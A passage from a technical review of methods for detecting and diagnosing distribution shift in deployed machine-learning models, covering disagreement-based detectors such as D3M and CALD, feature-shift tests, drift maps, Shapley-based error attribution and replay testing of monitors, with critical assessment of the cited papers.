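| DoC | 10.5 points | 17% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Bound from class scores, no margin | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |
| Bound from class scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Bound from features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

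The confidence-based methods are designed to give the most accurate estimate of the error rather than an upper limit on it, so 99% coverage isn't a fair standard for them. Still, ATC underestimated the error on 70% of the shifts, while an unbiased estimate with symmetric errors would do so about half the time.

Rosenfeld and Garg expected the weaker coverage after domain-adversarial training. A critic with a large discrepancy can also serve as a domain classifier, with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2 on balanced data, because its disagreement with f indicates which distribution an input comes from. Training that makes source and target hard to tell apart therefore keeps the critic's discrepancy small, even if the true error is high.

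If the bound stays within the tolerance, the shift is harmless under the stated assumption. A bound above the tolerance is only weak evidence of harm, because the bound from class scores differed from the true error by 15 points on average. A model whose error had stayed at 5% could easily have a bound of 20%.

### D3M

Detectron and the disagreement discrepancy both require training during deployment, with source data at hand. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor designed to need neither, since hospitals may not be allowed to keep the patient data used for training and small devices may not have room for training data. The method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), has three stages.

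The deployed model is a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer outputs a normal distribution for every class score instead of a single value. The model averages the resulting class probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average.

**Calibrate.** D3M takes a random batch of held-out source inputs, draws scores from these distributions, converts them to probabilities and samples a label for each input. Each set of labels serves as the predictions of an alternative model. D3M draws K such sets, computes how often each disagrees with the deployed model and records the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this for many source batches.

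During deployment, D3M computes the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if that rate reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values.

The random labels make D3M much faster than Detectron, but they also change what it measures. Because D3M draws each label separately, the expected disagreement rate is 1 minus the average probability of the predicted class, after a temperature adjustment. If that probability is 0.9 for each of 100 inputs, the disagreement rate averages 10%, and the highest of 100 draws is typically around 17% or 18%. If the probability falls to 0.8, the highest rate rises to about 30%. D3M is therefore similar to the average-confidence methods in the last section, and it can miss new inputs on which the model is wrong but confident. It also draws labels without checking that an alternative model would still fit the source data.

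The theory covers an idealized version for two classes, which searches every classifier whose source error is at most that of the deployed model, ε_f. It compares the highest disagreement with f that any of these classifiers reaches on the source with the highest on the target. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if at least one classifier disagrees with f more on the target than on the source. The guarantees are then as follows:

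- If the shift is not deteriorating in this sense, the false alarm rate exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of training cases grows.
- If the highest disagreement is greater on the target, the power approaches 100% with enough training cases and new inputs.
- If a shift is deteriorating but the highest disagreement is no greater on the target, the power stays close to the false alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

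To see how the last case arises, suppose only two alternative classifiers fit the source data. One disagrees with f on 10% of source inputs and 4% of target inputs, and the other on 2% and 8%. The second shows that the shift is deteriorating, but the highest disagreement rate falls from 10% to 8%, so the test raises no alarm. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives then fit the source data and those that do can't disagree with it much there.

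Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three data sets used to test Detectron. With 10, 20 and 50 inputs, it detected 40%, 45% and 74% of shifts on CIFAR-10.1, 89%, 93% and 99% on Camelyon17, and 38%, 25% and 69% on the heart disease data. The heart disease results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs at 50 inputs. The researchers admit that D3M is noisier than its rivals and needs careful tuning.

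They describe D3M's power as comparable to that of the best methods, but the comparison seems to give D3M an advantage. D3M ran at a false alarm rate of 10%, while the figures for the other methods match, to two decimal places, those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. The comparison also leaves out the entropy version of Detectron, which detected every shift on the heart disease data with 50 inputs.

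A test on hospital records is more informative about benign shifts. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. After training on data from before 2018, it lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. In a second experiment, the training data contained only patients aged 18 to 52, and accuracy fell as the share of patients from other age groups grew. D3M and all the other methods detected this shift.

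### CALD, for models that learn from their input

Prior-fitted networks (PFNs) such as TabPFN and TabICL are recent models for tables that train once on millions of synthetic data sets. Given a table of labelled cases and some new rows, a PFN predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without adjusting its weights for the task. Detectron and D3M assume a model trained for one task, so Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed a different test, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), in *When to Trust a PFN*.

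CALD requires an anchor set, a small set of labelled source cases that are not in the table given to the model. For each batch of new inputs, it works as follows:

1. Record the model's predictions for the batch.
2. Fine-tune only the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 short steps. The loss is the cross-entropy on the anchor set plus Detectron's disagreement cross-entropy on the batch.
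3. Record the loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
4. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss is below the 5% quantile of its values in 50 calibration runs with source batches.

A low anchor loss sets off the alarm because it means that the decoder could contradict its earlier predictions without getting worse on familiar cases. If the batch resembles the anchor set, the two aims conflict. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. A small step with learning rate η changes the anchor loss by approximately

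−η (‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩).

If ‖g_a‖² is 1 and the inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is −0.8, as it might be for a source batch, the anchor loss falls by only 0.2η. The loss falls by η if the inner product is zero, as it might be for very different inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 data sets, seven of which were images or text that other networks had converted into numerical features. They classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table shows how often CALD raised an alarm for batches of 128 shifted inputs.

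| Data set | Fall in accuracy, points | Alarms with TabPFN | Alarms with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | −9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | −2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | 1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables (income) | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 4.5 | 73% | 3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
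| Camelyon17 | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (bird images) | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Five of the seven benign shifts set off frequent alarms with at least one of the models. For bank marketing and CelebA, this is partly due to the 4.8-point threshold, which comes from a Hoeffding margin for 1,280 cases and not from a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. With a tolerance of four points, the alarms on these two datasets would be correct. The alarms on diabetes readmission would be false at any positive tolerance, because accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

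CALD did better with TabICL, especially when the shift affected subgroups. The researchers suggest this is because TabICL's decoder is about ten times larger and can change its answers for one group without changing them for others.

They also claim that CALD best balances detecting harmful shifts and ignoring benign ones. The averages over the table support this only for TabICL. With TabICL, CALD detected 95% of the harmful shifts and gave no alarm for 57% of the benign ones. A simple test on the highest class probability, which requires no fine-tuning, scored 95% and 45%. With TabPFN, CALD scored 77% and 47%, while GradOrth, another of the 15 rival methods, scored 76% and 64%.

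The results in the table also have no false alarm guarantee. When new batches come from the source and all settings are fixed in advance, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1) for K calibration runs, or about 7% here. But the researchers chose the learning rate separately for each combination of data set and model, using batches they knew to be shifted. In deployment, no such batches would be available for a new shift. The researchers report that a single fixed learning rate gave similar average power, with false alarm rates close to the limit.

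The main theorem states that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted inputs if the shift is severe enough. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none of them. They therefore measured the conflict between the gradients directly. On nine of the ten, it was weaker for shifted inputs than for source inputs, as the theory assumes. This supports the explanation of how CALD works, but it doesn't guarantee that CALD will detect a particular shift.

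### From disagreement to harm

When two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. The share of target inputs on which f and g disagree is therefore no greater than the sum of their target errors, which gives

R_T(f) ≥ share of target inputs on which f and g disagree − R_T(g).

Proving harm in this way requires an alternative model with a low error on the target data, and nobody can check that error without labels. Suppose g contradicts f on 30% of new inputs in a two-class problem. The error of f is at least 30% if g is right every time they disagree, but zero if g is wrong every time and both are right on all other inputs. g was trained to contradict f on these inputs whether or not f was right, so there is little reason to trust g over f.

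In the opening example, the models disagreed on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, which showed that several cutoffs fit the source data. If the true cutoff is 0.45, the deployed model classifies all these inputs correctly and the shift is benign.

The D3M paper tries to connect disagreement to harm with a lemma. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the labelling rule has not changed and that the total variation distance between source and target is at most κ. They show that the deployed model's error has risen if its disagreement with an accurate alternative is higher on the target than on the source by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε limits the source errors. But disagreement between two models can rise by at most κ, because the total variation distance limits the change in the probability of any event. With κ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by 70 percentage points when it can rise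 by at most 30. The condition can never hold for a real shift, so the lemma doesn't connect disagreement to harm.

On CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues found that as they added copies to the ensemble, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the images that no copy had yet contradicted. The images contradicted first therefore included a disproportionate number of the deployed model's mistakes. This makes sense if inputs unlike the source data are both easier to contradict and harder to classify.

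CALD can raise alarms about harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a model's accuracy changes only if inputs become more or less common in the region where it makes mistakes, whereas the anchor loss responds to changes anywhere. In a simulation with two classes of points, they moved the inputs parallel to the boundary between the classes, which left accuracy unchanged. CALD rarely detected a small move of this kind but raised alarms about larger ones.

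A lack of disagreement doesn't prove that predictions are right either. In the opening example, no single cutoff can disagree with the deployed model near 2, but the true label there may still be 0. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the type of model it uses is too simple. A more flexible type can disagree on more inputs, including many where the deployed model is right.

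These methods also cannot detect a concept shift on familiar inputs, such as the revised disease definition described earlier. All four use only source data and unlabelled new inputs, so Detectron would still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however many diagnoses had become wrong. Nguyen and colleagues exclude both concept shift and pure label shift from CALD's scope.

The contradictions behind an alarm can help decide which cases to label first. Suppose Detectron finds contradictions on 15 of 50 new inputs. If an expert finds that the deployed model is wrong on 12 of those 15, its error rate on the batch is at least 24%. If the model is right on all 15, it may still be wrong on some of the other 35, and finding out would require labeling a random sample of them.

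## Finding what changed and which change raised the error

After an alarm, an engineer still has to find out what changed, because the remedy depends on it. If a laboratory has changed its units, the engineer can convert the values, but a new group of patients may require new labels and retraining. If the error has risen, the engineer also needs to estimate how much each part of the change contributed.

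### Looking at the most distinctive cases

A domain classifier's ranking of the new inputs can show what a shift looks like, as well as suggest which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues found the highest- and lowest-ranked images useful for describing the shifts in all their experiments. For the MNIST sixes, the ranking only suggested where to look. They then subtracted the average six in one set from the average six in the other, which revealed the slant and showed that the test sixes are also more open and centred. They also tried to find examples without a domain classifier, by looking for cases whose removal would sharply raise another test's p-value, but the results were unremarkable.

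The domain classifier's highest probabilities also help to distinguish familiar cases that have become more common from new ones. In the two-class example where the share of class 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the target density is never more than 0.7/0.3 times the source density. A calibrated classifier trained on equally large source and target samples would therefore give no input a probability above 0.7 of coming from the target, and the top-ranked inputs would be ordinary members of class 0. An input of a kind that the source never contained would get a probability near 1. As with the hospital logo earlier, the most recognizable change need not be the one that causes errors.

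### Which features moved

For tabular data, an engineer usually wants to know which columns have shifted. Testing each column separately can give the wrong answer when features are correlated, because a change in one feature also affects the features that depend on it. If a clinic starts to see taller patients, their weights change as well, so separate tests would flag both columns even though the distribution of weight at any given height is the same.

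Separate tests can also miss a change altogether. Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, consider an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays its readings from an earlier day. The replayed readings have the usual distribution, but they no longer match those of nearby sensors. The researchers therefore test each feature given all the others. For feature j, the null hypothesis is

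P_T(x_j | x_−j) = P_S(x_j | x_−j) for all values of x_−j,

where x_−j stands for every feature except j. In the clinic, this hypothesis is true for weight given height, so a good test would not flag weight.

Suppose the readings of two sensors each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best prediction of sensor A is 0.9 times the reading of sensor B, with a typical error of 0.44. If an attacker replays old readings on sensor A, the typical error rises to 1.35, while each sensor's own distribution stays the same. But predictions of B from A get worse by the same amount, so the data do not show which sensor the attacker controls. A third sensor that still agrees with B would show that the attacker controls A.

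Estimating a separate conditional distribution for every feature is slow. Kulinski and colleagues instead fit one density model to each sample and compare the gradients of the log densities. Since p(x) = p(x_j | x_−j) p(x_−j), and the last factor does not depend on x_j,

∂ log p(x) / ∂x_j = ∂ log p(x_j | x_−j) / ∂x_j.

One gradient calculation therefore covers all the features. The statistic for feature j is the average squared difference between the two models' derivatives with respect to x_j. Resampling from the pooled data gives the threshold, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of features. If any feature's statistic exceeds its threshold, the method selects the feature with the largest statistic.

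In simulations with 25 sensors, the attacker controlled one unknown sensor. The table shows precision, then recall. Precision is the share of reported attacks that were real and for which the method named the right sensor. Recall is the share of real attacks for which the method named the right sensor. Mutual information measures how much the other sensors reveal about the compromised one.

| Mutual information | Density gradients | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
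|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93%, 96% | 65%, 82% |
| 0.1 | 92%, 86% | 61%, 70% |
| 0.05 | 87%, 55% | 56%, 52% |
| 0.01 | 61%, 13% | 48%, 36% |

Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests had a recall of zero at every level, as expected, since the attack preserves each sensor's distribution. The gradient method took 0.04 seconds per test, compared with 2.2 seconds for the nearest-neighbour method. Locating three compromised sensors was harder. Even with a mutual information of 0.2, precision and recall were between 71% and 81% in three of the four simulated networks and no more than 50% in the fourth. The method also required the number of compromised sensors in advance.

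Ordinary drift was a more serious problem. On real records of household energy use, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths, the test always reported an attack, because the data were changing anyway. When the researchers allowed for this by drawing the comparison samples from contiguous stretches of time, recall fell to 9%, 2% and 0%. When they instead removed the drift by shuffling the records in time, recall was at least 83% on all three data sets. An engineer looking for a broken sensor therefore needs a good model of how the readings normally change.

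### Mapping drift over time

Another approach is to measure how far each feature and combination of features has moved, and to plot the results over time. Webb, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, call the result a concept drift map. They divide every numerical feature into five bins with equal numbers of cases, then compute the total variation distance between two periods for P(x), P(y) and the joint distribution. For the relation between inputs and labels, they average the distance over the inputs:

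drift in P(y|x) = Σ_x ½ (P_t(x) + P_u(x)) × ½ Σ_y |P_t(y|x) − P_u(y|x)|,

where t and u are the two periods. A similar formula covers P(x|y).

The separate measurements are necessary because adding a feature can never reduce the total variation distance. With many features, small differences add up, and the distance may approach 1 whatever has changed. Chance differences add up too, because ten features with five bins each have almost ten million combinations.

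Webb and colleagues measured drift in electricity prices and demand in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria by comparing the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after. Drift in the inputs jumped on 2 May 1997, when a trial national market began. Until then, the records of Victorian price, Victorian demand and transfers between the states had been constant. The New South Wales features drifted about as much as before. A single drift figure would have shown the jump but not which three of the five features caused it.

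The choice of period also affects the map. In airline data, the mix of flights changed sharply from Friday to Saturday and again on Sunday, mostly in the time of day. But the first two whole weeks were nearly the same, so a daily comparison would have raised an alarm about an ordinary weekend. When later weeks differed, they did so mainly in airports and flight lengths.

A third map compared satellite images of French farmland in May and November. The drift was 0.68 in the inputs and 0.48 in P(y|x). It was zero in the labels because each location had one land-use label for the whole year. Wheat and rapeseed changed a lot between the two dates because farmers had harvested them, whereas maize fields looked like bare soil on both dates. P(y|x) can stay the same when P(x) changes and P(y) does not, although Webb and colleagues argue that it must change. In the earlier covariate shift example,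 the two clusters moved from ±1 to ±2 while P(y|x) and the equal class shares stayed the same. The 0.48 was measured separately, so it does not depend on their argument.

### Testing each part of the distribution

Drift maps do not control false alarms. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, add formal tests in a method called DetectShift. It requires some labelled target cases and tests five hypotheses: that the joint distribution, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) are each unchanged. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, from source to target, which can be split in two ways:

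KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y).

In the two-class example with centres at ±1, the share of class 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives a joint divergence of 0.339. When the divergence is split between P(y) and P(x|y), all of it comes from P(y). When it is split between P(x) and P(y|x), 0.184 comes from P(x) and 0.155 from P(y|x). Testing only P(x) and P(y|x) would therefore make the shift look like a mixture of covariate and concept shift. Label shift is the simpler description because P(x|y) is the only one of the five distributions that has not changed.

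DetectShift estimates the divergences for x, y and the pair (x, y) with three domain classifiers, and finds the conditional ones by subtraction. It obtains the p-values by simulation:

- For the joint distribution, P(x) and P(y), it runs an ordinary permutation test.
- For P(x|y), it shuffles source and target cases only within each class.
- For P(y|x), it trains a model to predict label probabilities and replaces the target labels with random draws from that model.

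The first four tests keep the false alarm rate at or below α when the labels are discrete. The false alarm rate of the P(y|x) test can exceed α by as much as the total variation distance between the simulated and true joint distributions of the labels. Small errors in the model add up over many cases, so this bound can become looser as the test sample grows.

Maia Polo and colleagues created pure label shifts in image and text data. Their method, DetectShift, correctly detected a change in every distribution it tested except P(x|y), which a pure label shift leaves unchanged. They also simulated a shift and added irrelevant features to the data. A test based on binned total variation distance, which Webb and colleagues use in their maps, had about the same power with four features as DetectShift had with 400.

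In Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, the distribution of the features moved steadily away from the starting month. From February 2020, changes in P(y) and P(y|x) made up a larger share of the total shift. The labels extended three months ahead, so by then they covered the start of the pandemic. The researchers speculate that lenders' relief measures may have changed who paid late.

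In another experiment, the researchers gradually mixed handwritten digits from a second collection, USPS, into MNIST. DetectShift detected a change in P(x) but no clear change in P(y|x). Reweighting the training data to correct for covariate shift then improved predictions on the mixed data. Each sample had only about 310 test images, so the test could have missed a change in P(y|x), but the improvement supports the choice to reweight.

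### Splitting a rise in error

None of these measurements shows how much a change affected a particular model. With labels for both the source and target data, an engineer can measure the rise in error and attribute part of it to each change.

Suppose groups A and B make up 80% and 20% of cases, and a model's error rates in them are 5% and 20%. Later the groups are equally common and the error in B has risen to 30%. The overall error has gone from 8% to 17.5%. To separate the two changes, apply one at a time:

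| Order | Error in between | Due to the mix of groups | Due to the changed relation in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 12.5% | 4.5 points | 5 points |
| Relation first | 10% | 7.5 points | 2 points |

The two changes add up to the full 9.5 points in either order, but the order affects how much is attributed to each. B's share of cases grew by 30 percentage points and its error rose by ten points, so together the changes add three points (0.30 × 10) that neither would add alone. Those three points are attributed to whichever change is applied last.

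The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over all the orders. Here it assigns (4.5 + 7.5)/2 = 6 points to the mix and (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 points to the relation. For any number of changes, the share of change d is

the average over all orders of v(C and d) − v(C),

where C is the set of changes that come before d and v is the rise in error when only the changes in brackets have happened. The shares always add up to the total rise.

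The average is fair to both changes, but it can differ from the benefit of repairing one of them. If the engineer could restore the old relation in B, the error would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%. That is a drop of five points rather than 3.5, because the new mix of cases would remain.

The split also depends on what the records contain. Suppose a third of group B were difficult cases with a 40% error rate and the rest had a 10% error rate, for an overall rate of 20%. If difficult cases then became two thirds of the group, the error rate in B would rise to 30%, even though the rate for each kind of case stayed the same. An analysis that included difficulty would attribute all 9.5 points to the change in mix.

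### Comparing errors where source and target overlap

With many features, there may be no ready-made groups, and some target inputs may have no counterpart in the source. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two relations only on inputs that both distributions contain. They define a shared distribution with density

p_sh(x) ∝ p_S(x) p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)),

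which is high where both densities are high and zero where either is zero. Let r_S(x) be the model's expected loss at x under the source's label probabilities, and r_T(x) its expected loss under the target's. Then

R_T − R_S = (E_sh[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + E_sh[r_T − r_S] + (E_T[r_T] − E_sh[r_T]).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum is exact. In the example above, the shared distribution is 68.3% group A and 31.7% group B. The table lists the three contributions, with the remedies that Cai and colleagues suggest for an employment model. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland.

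| Difference in error | Points in the example | What a large value would mean for the employment model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From source to shared inputs | 1.76 | Maryland has more people from groups that were already hard to predict | Reweight the West Virginia data |
| From old to new relation on shared inputs | 3.17 | People with the same recorded features have different chances of employment | Collect labels in Maryland or add features |
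| From shared to target inputs | 4.57 | The model does badly on people who were rare or absent in West Virginia | Survey those people and retrain |

The weights for the shared distribution can be computed from a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equally large samples from the source and target, and c(x) is its estimated probability that input x came from the target, each source case gets a weight proportional to c(x) and each target case a weight proportional to 1 − c(x). Before rescaling, these weights can't exceed 1, whereas the density ratio used for ordinary reweighting can be very large.

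The shared distribution can be defined in other ways. Using the smaller of the two densities would reduce the relation's contribution in the example from 3.17 to 2.86 points. Cai and colleagues report that such choices made little difference to their qualitative conclusions. They also warn against reading much into how the effect of the inputs divides between the first and third rows. If the model fails on inputs that the source never contained, the third row also cannot show whether the relation there has changed, because no source labels exist for those inputs.

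The features x can be replaced by any other description of a case, such as a few selected columns, a network's internal features or the label. With the label, the formula measures how much of the rise in error comes from the change in class shares.

### Attribution to causal mechanisms

A distribution with many variables can change in more than two ways. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a causal graph to decide which changes to consider. The graph divides the joint distribution into one mechanism for each variable, P(variable | its direct causes). If only height changes in the clinic example and height influences weight, they attribute the change to height alone.

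The approach builds on a 2021 method by Budhathoki and colleagues that attributes a change in the joint distribution to individual mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in a model's performance instead. The answers can differ greatly, since a large change in a variable may have no effect on the model's error. Their method has three steps:

1. For each mechanism, train domain classifiers to estimate how much more probable a variable's value is in the target than in the source, given its causes.
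2. For every set of mechanisms, multiply these ratios to get weights for the source cases, and compute the model's weighted loss. This estimates the loss if only those mechanisms had changed.
3. Use the Shapley formula to divide the total change in loss among the mechanisms.

Ten mechanisms have 1,024 possible sets, so larger problems need approximations.

The assumed causal graph can affect how much of a rise in error is attributed to each change. In the two-class example, the error rate rose by 8.2 points, from 13.9% to 22.1%, when the share of class 1 fell from 0.7 to 0.3. If the label causes the inputs, the change in P(y) accounts for all 8.2 points. An analyst who assumed that the inputs cause the label would divide the rise between P(x) and P(y|x). Reweighting the inputs gave an error of 17.3%, so changing P(x) first would attribute 3.4 points to P(x) and 4.8 to P(y|x).

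Zhang and colleagues make a similar point with a linear model whose squared error rises by the same amount in two cases. In the first, the label causes the input and the label's mean changes. In the second, the input causes the label and the input's mean changes. They conclude that attribution requires knowing the causal structure. Here, labelled data from both environments would also distinguish the cases, because only P(x|y) stays the same in the first and only P(y|x) in the second. When several mechanisms change at once, there may be no unchanged distribution from which to infer the causal structure.

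The method assumes that the graph is correct, that the data include every variable in it, that the mechanisms change independently, and that the source covers the target values of each mechanism. If the target includes an entirely new kind of patient, the last assumption fails, and Cai and colleagues' third term is the safer summary.

### Which types of shift are common

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common type, although existing benchmarks had concentrated on covariate shift. Error estimates that use importance weights assume that P(y|x) has not changed, so they can be unreliable on tabular data.

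Five data sets are too few to establish how often each type occurs in general, and the result partly depends on which features the tables contain. Cai and colleagues list measurement errors, changes in behaviour and unrecorded factors as causes of a change in P(y|x). The difficult cases in group B were an unrecorded factor. An image often contains most of what a person needs to label it, whereas a table of age, education and occupation leaves out much of what determines someone's income. P(y|x) therefore plausibly changes more often in tabular data than in images, but a team can sometimes remove the apparent concept shift by adding a feature.

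### Faults in the data pipeline

The recorded features can also change when the people have not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose features come from a pipeline of tables and calculations. In one example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. Recorded activity also falls if the pipeline fails to match subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, but this doesn't make anyone more likely to leave.

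An estimate of the model's performance can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong cause for the shift. The researchers compared two methods that estimate performance without current labels. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport, as they used it, assumes that only the records have changed, so it pairs new inputs with labelled reference cases and carries the labels over. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

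| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. When both changes occurred, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had not changed. Importance weighting failed on the faulty records because it gave more weight to reference subscribers with zero activity. Those subscribers really had stopped listening, so they were more likely to leave than the active subscribers whose records had gone missing.

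Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on labelled reference data:

1. Use the pipeline's own logs to identify faults and their extent, such as the share of failed matches.
2. Apply the same faults to the reference cases. For example, if 30% of current cases have lost their age and the pipeline fills in an average, do the same to a random 30% of reference cases.
3. Reweight the reference cases to match the current population, using only features that the faults have not affected.
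4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known labels.

To estimate the benefit of a repair, the engineer repeats the test without the fault and takes the difference between the two error rates. If a pipeline fault caused the extra errors in group B, a test on the old population, where B is 20% of cases, would estimate the benefit at two points, while the benefit on the current population is five points.

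The researchers introduced six types of fault into real data, including missing fields, outdated snapshots and changed category codes. The data came from 12 data sets in the TableShift benchmark and three prediction tasks that run over time. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

| Method | TableShift | Subscribers leaving | Loan default |
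|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Reproducing the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproducing the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproducing both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both gave the best estimates here and in most other comparisons, but assuming no change was more accurate for the F1-score on loan defaults. Reweighting also made estimates of a repair's benefit more accurate for every reported combination of data, fault and performance measure. For missing data in the subscription task, it reduced the average error of the estimated gain in accuracy from 1.6 to 0.9 points.

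A simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscription model illustrates how an engineer might use the results. In week 6, the pipeline failed to find many subscribers' profiles, but fixing this would have improved the model only a little. An incorrect table of payment methods did more harm. In week 9, correcting the units of monetary amounts was the most valuable repair, but it appeared to make the model slightly worse when tested without reweighting. In week 12, refreshing an outdated activity snapshot would have lowered the F1-score.

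The estimate missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The deterioration also occurred without the simulated faults, and the researchers did not establish its cause. Their reweighting assumes that the distribution of other features and labels stays the same among cases with the same values of the unaffected features, so it cannot reproduce a change within those groups. In most tests, the researchers also gave the method correct information about the faults. When four faults occurred together and the researchers left some out of that information, the estimates became less accurate with each omission. Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the method on faults in a working system, where an engineer would first have to find them.

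## Checking a monitor and acting on its alarms

A monitor that never raises an alarm may be broken, and staff soon ignore one that raises an alarm every week. Before relying on a monitor, a team should test it on data where they already know whether a shift occurred, and decide how they will respond to an alarm.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, the team takes a past period whose labels have since arrived, feeds its data to the monitor in the original order, and records when the monitor would have fired. The labels show the weeks in which the model's risk rose by more than the tolerance. The replay should use the same batch sizes and label delays as the live system, because both affect the result.

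Periods without drift show whether a monitor's actual false alarm rate matches the intended one. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tested the population stability index, with its common threshold of 0.2, on 30 simulated days without drift. The index raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 cases, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two days with batches of 200.

Such a replay can also reveal faults in the set-up. At a significance level of 0.05, a test should fire on about 1.5 of 30 unshifted days, but MMD averaged at most 0.4 alarms. Its alarm counts were identical with and without the Bonferroni correction at every batch size, although the paper reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. Either result would be a reason to inspect the code before trusting the detector.

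A monitor that raises no alarms for a year may still be working properly. If it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each week without shift, it has a 7% chance of raising none in 52 such weeks.

The team should set the thresholds on unshifted data, because nobody can tune them on a shift that has not happened yet. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to calibrate each detector to raise no alarms on a set of artificial streams without drift, then tested the calibrated detectors on different artificial streams. DDM failed the calibration because it raised false alarms at every setting tried. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, passed only at a threshold that made it miss every drift in one family of streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of those drifts.

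The error-based detectors that passed also fired on a pure covariate shift. The paper counts this against them because their alarms imply that the model needs retraining. But if the inputs had moved to a region where the model errs more often, the alarms correctly indicated harm, even though retraining was the wrong remedy. The paper's own monitor had no false alarms and no misses, but the comparison used only ten random versions of each stream. With no false alarms in ten streams, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% per stream, at 95% confidence.

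Long replays also show whether the reference data go out of date. When Solozobov replayed 11 years of loans against a fixed reference, natural drift alone pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in later periods. Updating the reference avoids this, and the monitor in *What Changed?* does so after every alarm. But if the team updates the reference before dealing with a harmful shift, the monitor will treat the shift as normal.

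### Synthetic and natural shifts

Past data may contain no harmful shift, so researchers often simulate one by adding noise, removing a class or swapping features, so that they know exactly what changed and by how much. But the best detector for simulated shifts may not be the best for natural ones. For example, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on a classifier's outputs beat the domain classifier on the simulated image shifts described earlier, yet had less than half the domain classifier's power on the natural shift in the heart disease data with 50 patients.

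Collections of natural shifts include WILDS, which contains the Camelyon17 tissue images, and TableShift, which covers tabular data. The WILDS data sets were chosen because ordinary models lose accuracy on them, so WILDS is better for measuring a monitor's power than for measuring its false alarms on benign shifts.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used both kinds of shift. Their model predicted death within two weeks for patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They tested detectors on synthetic shifts and chose MMD applied to the model's outputs, although in the earlier image benchmark MMD had done worse than separate tests on the same kind of outputs.

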